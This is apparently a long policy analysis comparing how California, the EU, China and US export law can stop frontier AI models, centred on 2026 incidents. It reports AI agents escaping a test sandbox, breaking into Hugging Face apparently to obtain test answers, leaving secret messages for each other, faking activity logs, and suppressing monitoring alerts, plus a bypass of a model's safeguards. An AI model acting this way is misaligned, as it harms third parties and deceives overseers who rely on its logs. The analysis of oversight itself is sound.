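In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including an unreleased one, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. Agents running on the models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI explained its part five days later.

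On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
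- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody reported any injuries, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that counts as catastrophic, so only the fourth kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena reviewed its conditions in July and thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, though nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. KQED reads the exception as covering OpenAI's evaluation, but the wording does not support this. The last condition was the hardest to meet, because a break-in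 with limited financial damage is far less severe than mass casualties.

Better evidence of deception came in late August, after Snow testified, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The Office of Emergency Services still did not treat the hack as reportable. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Officials can reasonably doubt that the hack demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe, but they would need details to decide, and the report is supposed to supply them.

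Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI could have met its duty with a short confidential report. The public learned more from what Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI also controlled the outside inquiry, limiting the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

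On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the company supported the law only after Newsom signed it. Under its proposal, developers would monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise confidential information. This would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but might not cover a model that escaped its test environment without attacking anyone.

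### The Attorney General turns to older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta had been building an AI accountability programme since early in the year, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He announced an investigation of the hack in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports. He sued on 16 November.

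The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Nuisance law lets a court order someone to end conduct that endangers the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already got out.

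California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the hack.

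Bonta does not appear to have sued for SB 53's own penalties by early December 2026. He could still argue that OpenAI broke SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law can treat a business practice as unlawful if it breaches another statute. The older laws also let him ask for a court order, which SB 53 does not. California can therefore try to stop an AI developer, but it has to persuade a judge. It filed the case about four months after the hack. Three weeks after the Prelude vessel lost power, NOPSEMA set conditions for restarting it without going to court.

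Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law on 12 November. They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They could not seek SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can collect. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face hack and lists other incidents from press reports, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The companies may well argue, as the judge who blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium did, that one operator's failure does not show that all the others are dangerous. The groups can partly answer that agents from more than one of the five companies have acted without permission.

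States without a frontier AI law also demanded answers from OpenAI. Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint demand by 15 states on 3 August, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. Neither Iowa nor Alabama is among the three states that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as having such laws. A state can evidently demand answers after an incident without a law like SB 53. Such a law matters more for what a company has to write down beforehand.

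### What a published promise is worth

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework mostly risked embarrassment. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can compare the framework with what the company did and seek a penalty. The top danger level for hacking in OpenAI's framework is "Critical". After the July hack, Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether its models had reached that level, and OpenAI did not answer directly. Tyler Johnson, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, thought they had, on a plain reading of the framework. If the framework required safeguards at that level and OpenAI had gone ahead without them, the state would have had grounds to seek a penalty.

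A published threshold can also influence a company without a lawsuit. In August, another Fortune article (2026) reports, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for hacking and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. No regulator ordered these pauses, and OpenAI could end them when it chose.

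SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, which protects a company that honestly reports a test result that later turns out to be wrong.

Others can use the documents too. A hospital that buys AI services could write the developer's framework into its contract and sue if the developer broke it. An insurer could charge more after reading that nobody outside the company had tested a model. Journalists can compare one year's framework with the next. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents running inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and research OpenAI published a month later on how hard capable models are to supervise.

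Companies have an incentive to keep their failures private, because publishing them gives prosecutors evidence that less open rivals withhold. Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that do not, as long as reporting is mostly voluntary.

The penalty also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A developer that commits to testing every model before using it internally may owe up to $1 million if it skips a test, while one that promised to test "as appropriate" probably owes nothing.

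SB 53 requires frameworks to cover ten topics, which limits how little a company can write, and its rule on misleading statements makes it risky to advertise rigorous testing while promising none. Neither requirement sets a minimum level of safety. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Competition alone could explain this, but the law gave them no reason to keep the promises, since a developer can avoid a penalty for breaking a commitment by deleting it first.

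### A $1 million fine against a halt

The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, roughly the smallest the law can penalise, that is 0.2% of revenue, or about 17 and a half hours of sales. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is about 53 minutes of sales. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. Even the original amount would be less than nine hours of sales for the larger company. European fines, by contrast, can rise with a company's turnover.

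If a company cares only about money, a fine deters it when the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it exceeds the gain from the violation. If that probability is one in four, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $250,000. Summarising tests the company has already run costs much less, so the fine is large enough to make it file its reports.

Delaying a launch is much more expensive. Suppose a company has promised a test that takes two weeks, and its new model would bring in an extra $2 million a day. The company would gain $28 million by skipping the test. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty for each violation, the state would have to prove more than 28 separate violations to make skipping unprofitable. If the chance of paying were one in four, the state would have to prove more than 112. SB 53 does not define how to count violations. The Attorney General might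 argue that each day of non-compliance is a separate violation, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

In these figures, all the extra revenue is profit and sales lost to a delayed launch are never recovered. If the company later recovered half of those sales, the gain from skipping the test would fall to $14 million, still far above the fine.

If a regulator kept the same model off the market for 12 weeks, the length of time NOPSEMA's direction at Prelude remained in force, the company would lose $168 million in sales. A one-in-six chance of that loss would cancel out the $28 million it gained by skipping the test. A halt lasting only the two weeks needed to run the test would cost $28 million, so it would deter only a company that was certain to be caught.

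The profits Bonta is seeking from OpenAI would also grow with the gain, but a company that must return them only when caught still profits on average. A company that is caught would also pay lawyers and might lose customers or staff, which could easily cost more than SB 53's penalty. The law's deterrent effect on an expensive decision therefore depends mostly on whether anyone outside the company finds out.

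### New York and Illinois

When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. In the example above, a $3 million fine would still be about a ninth of the gain from skipping the test.

Hochul's office also announced a unit in New York's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports, whereas SB 53 does not assign anyone in California to read the frameworks. This is the larger difference, because a regulator who reads them every year is more likely to notice a broken commitment than one who starts after an accident.

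The outside evaluation that Illinois requires could expose a broken promise before anyone is hurt, but its value will depend on what evaluators can see and publish. They could learn little if a developer restricts them as tightly as OpenAI restricted the inquiry into the July hack.

Arnold and Llerena say all three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might escape mandatory reporting in all of them. They also object that some state laws restrict what agencies can share about internal use, because information about a dangerous unreleased model is of little use if it stays with an Illinois agency. None of the three states can refuse permission for a release.

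### The argument for "trust but verify"

The fullest defence of SB 53's design is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Lead writer Scott Singer and co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also worked on the 2025 state report in which Bommasani and colleagues first set out the approach. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

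Ziosi and her co-authors describe a dilemma in which early rules may lock in ineffective policies because AI changes so fast, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this by producing evidence that can guide stricter rules if they are needed. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, while public bodies check their claims.

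This is a good argument against writing detailed engineering standards for AI now. An official who had to set a safe level of hacking ability in 2025 would have had little evidence to base it on, and a bad threshold might have been hard to remove. The argument does less to justify leaving the state without emergency powers. A regulator can order a company to stop using one model after a break-in without deciding how all models should be built.

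Critics mainly question whether anyone verifies compliance. ARI, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

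The critics have the stronger argument on this point. In 2026 the most useful evidence came from a company that had been hacked, from OpenAI's own publications, and from investigators to whom OpenAI gave access on terms it set. The Attorney General had to use a subpoena, which he could have issued without SB 53.

The Carnegie analysis concedes part of this, saying that SB 53 should not be the last word and that California needs stronger independent evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. It also argues that early implementation decisions matter, such as how detailed frameworks should be. But SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services write regulations only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. Officials who want more detailed frameworks would have to persuade the companies, win a court case or go back to the legislature.

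By 1 January 2027 the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, under which OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents in 2027, and the first may leave out the hack, the best-known AI safety incident of the year.

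## What regulators in the European Union and China can stop

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict or withdraw an AI model. It cannot hold back a new model by withholding approval, because the EU's AI Act does not require approval. China requires companies to register chatbots and similar services before opening them to the public. Both regimes regulate products that people outside the company can use, and give regulators much less power over a model that a company is still testing.

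### What European law requires before a release

The AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes above a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that a model will cross it, but can argue that the model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as test results, the number of users and access to tools. The rules cover any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

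The Act's text, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, requires these developers to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have chosen to meet these duties by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. By the time they release a model, they also send a report on its risks and explain why they consider those risks acceptable. The AI Office can object to the report, but the company does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

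The Code is stricter than California's SB 53 before a release. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories should have independent outsiders evaluate each new model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days and, where appropriate, a version of the model with few safeguards. Meta has not signed, so it has to show the Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's duties, and can expect more questions.

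Signatories must also report a wider range of incidents than SB 53 covers:

| Incident | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Grave damage to people's health or basic rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. It must then send a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of the resolution. A break-in with limited financial damage can qualify as a reportable incident in Europe, although California officials decided that the Hugging Face hack did not meet their threshold.

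A wider duty still depends on the company to report. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes an incident in May in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required.

### From a question to a recall

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, while national authorities handle most other cases under the Act. The Commission's AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

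The European Commission can start by asking the developer for documents. Article 91 of the EU AI Act requires the request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and to warn of the fines for misleading answers. The AI Office can choose to talk to the developer first.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model after consulting a board of national representatives. *Article 92* of the AI Act also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to the model weights, the source code and the systems that run the model, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, so that the company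 cannot study the tests and prepare for them.

SB 53 gives American officials no comparable right to examine a model. The Commission still has to find people who can use its access. It can appoint outside experts, but it must first check whether they have had contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months, and many of the best-qualified evaluators work with the leading companies. In 2026 the Commission announced a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which it expects to be working in 2027.

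Article 93 contains the power to stop a model. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three things that it may request from a developer "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk;
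- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

The list does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties, so if the Commission thinks a developer's risk assessment is poor, it needs an evaluation before it can request better safeguards under the second item. The third item has no such condition, although a restriction is usually harsher. The Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, because it would have to defend a restriction in court as proportionate.

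Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. The Commission does not have to act, however serious the danger, whereas under Seveso III, the EU's directive on hazardous sites, authorities must prohibit the use of a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence on its face points to one. This power is the closest thing in European AI law to the notice that an offshore inspector can serve on a platform.

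The regulation's legal basis may be less secure. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses of the Act that let it write procedures for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that procedural rules cannot create a new power to stop a product. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict models and that the regulation only sets out how it may do so in an emergency.

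### Fines and appeals

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a request under Article 93. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

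The maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. In the earlier example, a company gained $28 million by skipping a two-week test. A chance of about one in eleven of paying the maximum fine would cancel that gain, so a developer motivated only by money would need to be very confident of escaping attention before skipping the test.

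The developer can defend itself before the Commission acts. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), whose procedural rights the AI Act extends to model developers, the Commission must give its exact grounds and allow the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an emergency it can act without waiting, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

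Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes. The company can see the documents that the findings mention, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the file without redactions. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

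The company can then go to the EU's courts. According to Mishcon's *Recital 169*, the courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Under the EU treaties, a challenge suspends a decision only if the court orders it. A restricted model would therefore normally stay restricted during the case, as a platform does while its operator appeals against a prohibition notice.

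### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia for information on safety, security and how they train their models. According to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and whether they follow the evaluators' advice.

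The AI Office also looked into the summer's break-ins. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

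On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

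By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI explained its part in the hack. The Commission evidently did not need a court to start asking questions, but it took about as long to prepare an investigation as California's Attorney General took to file a lawsuit. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

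### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic will probably depend on what the AI Act excludes. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2(8) also excludes such work from the Act. Both companies' models were being tested when they broke out, so some lawyers think the Act does not apply to the incidents.

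The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this reading some support because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development. A duty limited to finished products would have had little reason to mention development.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for a model the company has already released. Once a model is on the market, its developer has continuing duties, and a dangerous test of the model could show that the developer is not meeting them. OpenAI was testing several models, including an unreleased one, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Commission's case is probably weakest for the unreleased model, unless OpenAI later sold it in the EU. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as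 a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, so it is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply before a product exists. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside one.

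Internal use raises a similar problem. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company can place a model on the market by putting into service a system that contains it. The exception for some purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer that used such a model in its own EU offices might have to comply before any customer saw it. However, the Act counts a system as put into service only if it is for use in the Union, and the largest developers do most of their work in the United States.

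Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest measures concern the market. It can request that a company withdraw a model, but Article 93 does not expressly let it order the company to stop training the model or using it internally. The Commission would have to present such an order as a measure to reduce risk. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might require restrictions on internet access until a company had solved its safety problems. Such restrictions would have been more useful against the summer's break-ins than a ban on selling the models, since the agents involved were not serving customers.

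### China's registration before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes almost any chatbot open to the public in mainland China.

Formally, this is a filing, not a licence. The older rules on algorithms, which the Interim Measures rely on, even give a company ten working days after launch to file. But for generative AI, officials expect companies to file before launch. Baidu, a Chinese search company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited testers in March 2023 but to the general public only on 31 August, once the authorities had cleared a first group of services.

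The company assesses its own service or hires someone to do it, then applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. It also supplies test accounts so officials can question the model themselves. A company that builds an application on a model already on the register can use a simpler local procedure.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a 2024 technical document. The document lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", discrimination, copyright infringement and misuse of personal information. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90% acceptably.

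The company also has to show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

Because these standards are measurable, an official can reject an application for missing them without predicting a disaster. But they mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public. A model could meet them and still be very good at breaking into computers, because they do not measure hacking ability. The Chinese system shows that a government can make launches wait for an official decision, but it provides much less evidence that officials can judge the catastrophic risks that American safety frameworks address.

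The regulator counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024 and 346 at the end of March 2025. It publishes the names of services that pass but not how many applications it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate like the one in six for Australian safety cases.

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model and use it internally for months, including to write software, without registering it. If Chinese developers had run the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack, this registration system would not have required them to get permission first.

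### The four questions applied

| | EU, models with systemic risk | China, public generative AI services |
|---|---|---|
| May the operator start if the regulator stays silent? | Yes | No, in practice |
| Can the regulator reject the plan? | No, but it can request safeguards after an evaluation | Yes, by withholding registration |
| Can the regulator stop the activity? | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | It can suspend a service, or have a foreign one blocked |
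| Who decides on a restart? | The Act sets no procedure | The Interim Measures set no procedure, but a company is unlikely to reopen without official consent |

A company could release its model in the EU days after sending the AI Office a vague safety framework. In China, it would have to wait for a review before launching the model to the public, but the reviewers would spend more time on the model's answers than on the company's plans for managing dangerous capabilities.

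In the EU, a restart would depend on the terms the Commission set. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, then reopen proceedings to fine the developer if it breaks them. These commitments resemble the letters in which the NRC records what a reactor's owner has agreed to do, except that the commitments become legally binding. A nuclear plant's owner cannot simply switch to another reactor, but an AI developer, as Pandit pointed out, can tell regulators that it has shut down one model and is using a different one. It does not need the Commission's consent to release the replacement.

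## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic switched both off for all users worldwide. Anthropic had not needed a licence to release them. With no statute written for AI models, Commerce used export control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign rivals. It lifted the last of the controls 18 days later.

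### The order that disclaimed licensing

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI ten days earlier. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" for early access.

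Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the scheme as authority to demand a licence. But the section does not ban licensing, and a later clause leaves intact the powers agencies already have under other laws, which included Commerce's power over exports.

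### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. The American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

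The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply by disabling both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

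### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company a private "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has regularly used these letters to stop American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

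Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied the requirement to foreign persons from every country, including close allies, which the law firm calls unprecedented.

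The order covered Anthropic's own employees because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt. Giving the model to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco would therefore count as an export to India.

Commerce also had to treat a customer's use of the model as a release of the technology, which was the weakest part of its legal theory. Customers receive only the model's answers, not its weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the law did not already cover it.

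Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a patient expert can reconstruct much of the source code from one, so the possibility of laborious copying does not normally count as a release.

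The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the legal authority plausible and suggested that answers useful for building a cyberweapon might themselves count as controlled technology. He thought the export rules fitted the model weights best. But a control on the weights would mainly reach Anthropic's foreign staff, and might shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

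### Why a rule about nationality stopped everyone

Commerce did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the requirement took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, since an email address and a payment card do not show citizenship.

Business customers were no easier to sort. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee might use the model through a sales platform or coding tool with it built in, without logging in to Anthropic's service. Anthropic could in principle have applied for export licences, but that process suits a chipmaker with a list of buyers, whereas Anthropic described its model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

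Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But the terms on which Mythos 5 returned support the practical explanation, because Commerce itself gave up sorting users by nationality and approved named organisations, including their foreign staff.

### Two accounts of the reason

Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only orally. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reports. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said another part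 of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses models. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but did not have to approve the letter.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated a grave weakness, and officials asked the company to fix it or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused, so officials turned to export controls as a last resort. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, lends some support to part of this account by citing a Politico report that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

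Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the weakness was narrow and that no developer can build safeguards that are impossible to bypass. It later reported that many less capable public models, including some from competitors, could do the same things. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a product to defend. But it also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That fits poorly with Kessler's account, in which CAISI does the department's assessments. Commerce could settle the point by publishing what CAISI found.

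Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in conflict. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its military contracts. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is challenging in court (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, publicly celebrated the export order. Because of this history, outsiders could not simply trust an unexplained decision, though the history does not prove that the security concern was a pretext.

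### Eighteen days of negotiation

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he had decided that adequate safeguards were in place for Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access, but Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline until Anthropic restored access on 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the remaining controls.

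In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research.

Lutnick said he lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He also described his department's role in terms that fit a licensing authority, writing on X that it had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

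No court ruled on Commerce's legal theory, so the department can try it again. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

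### OpenAI agrees to a limited launch

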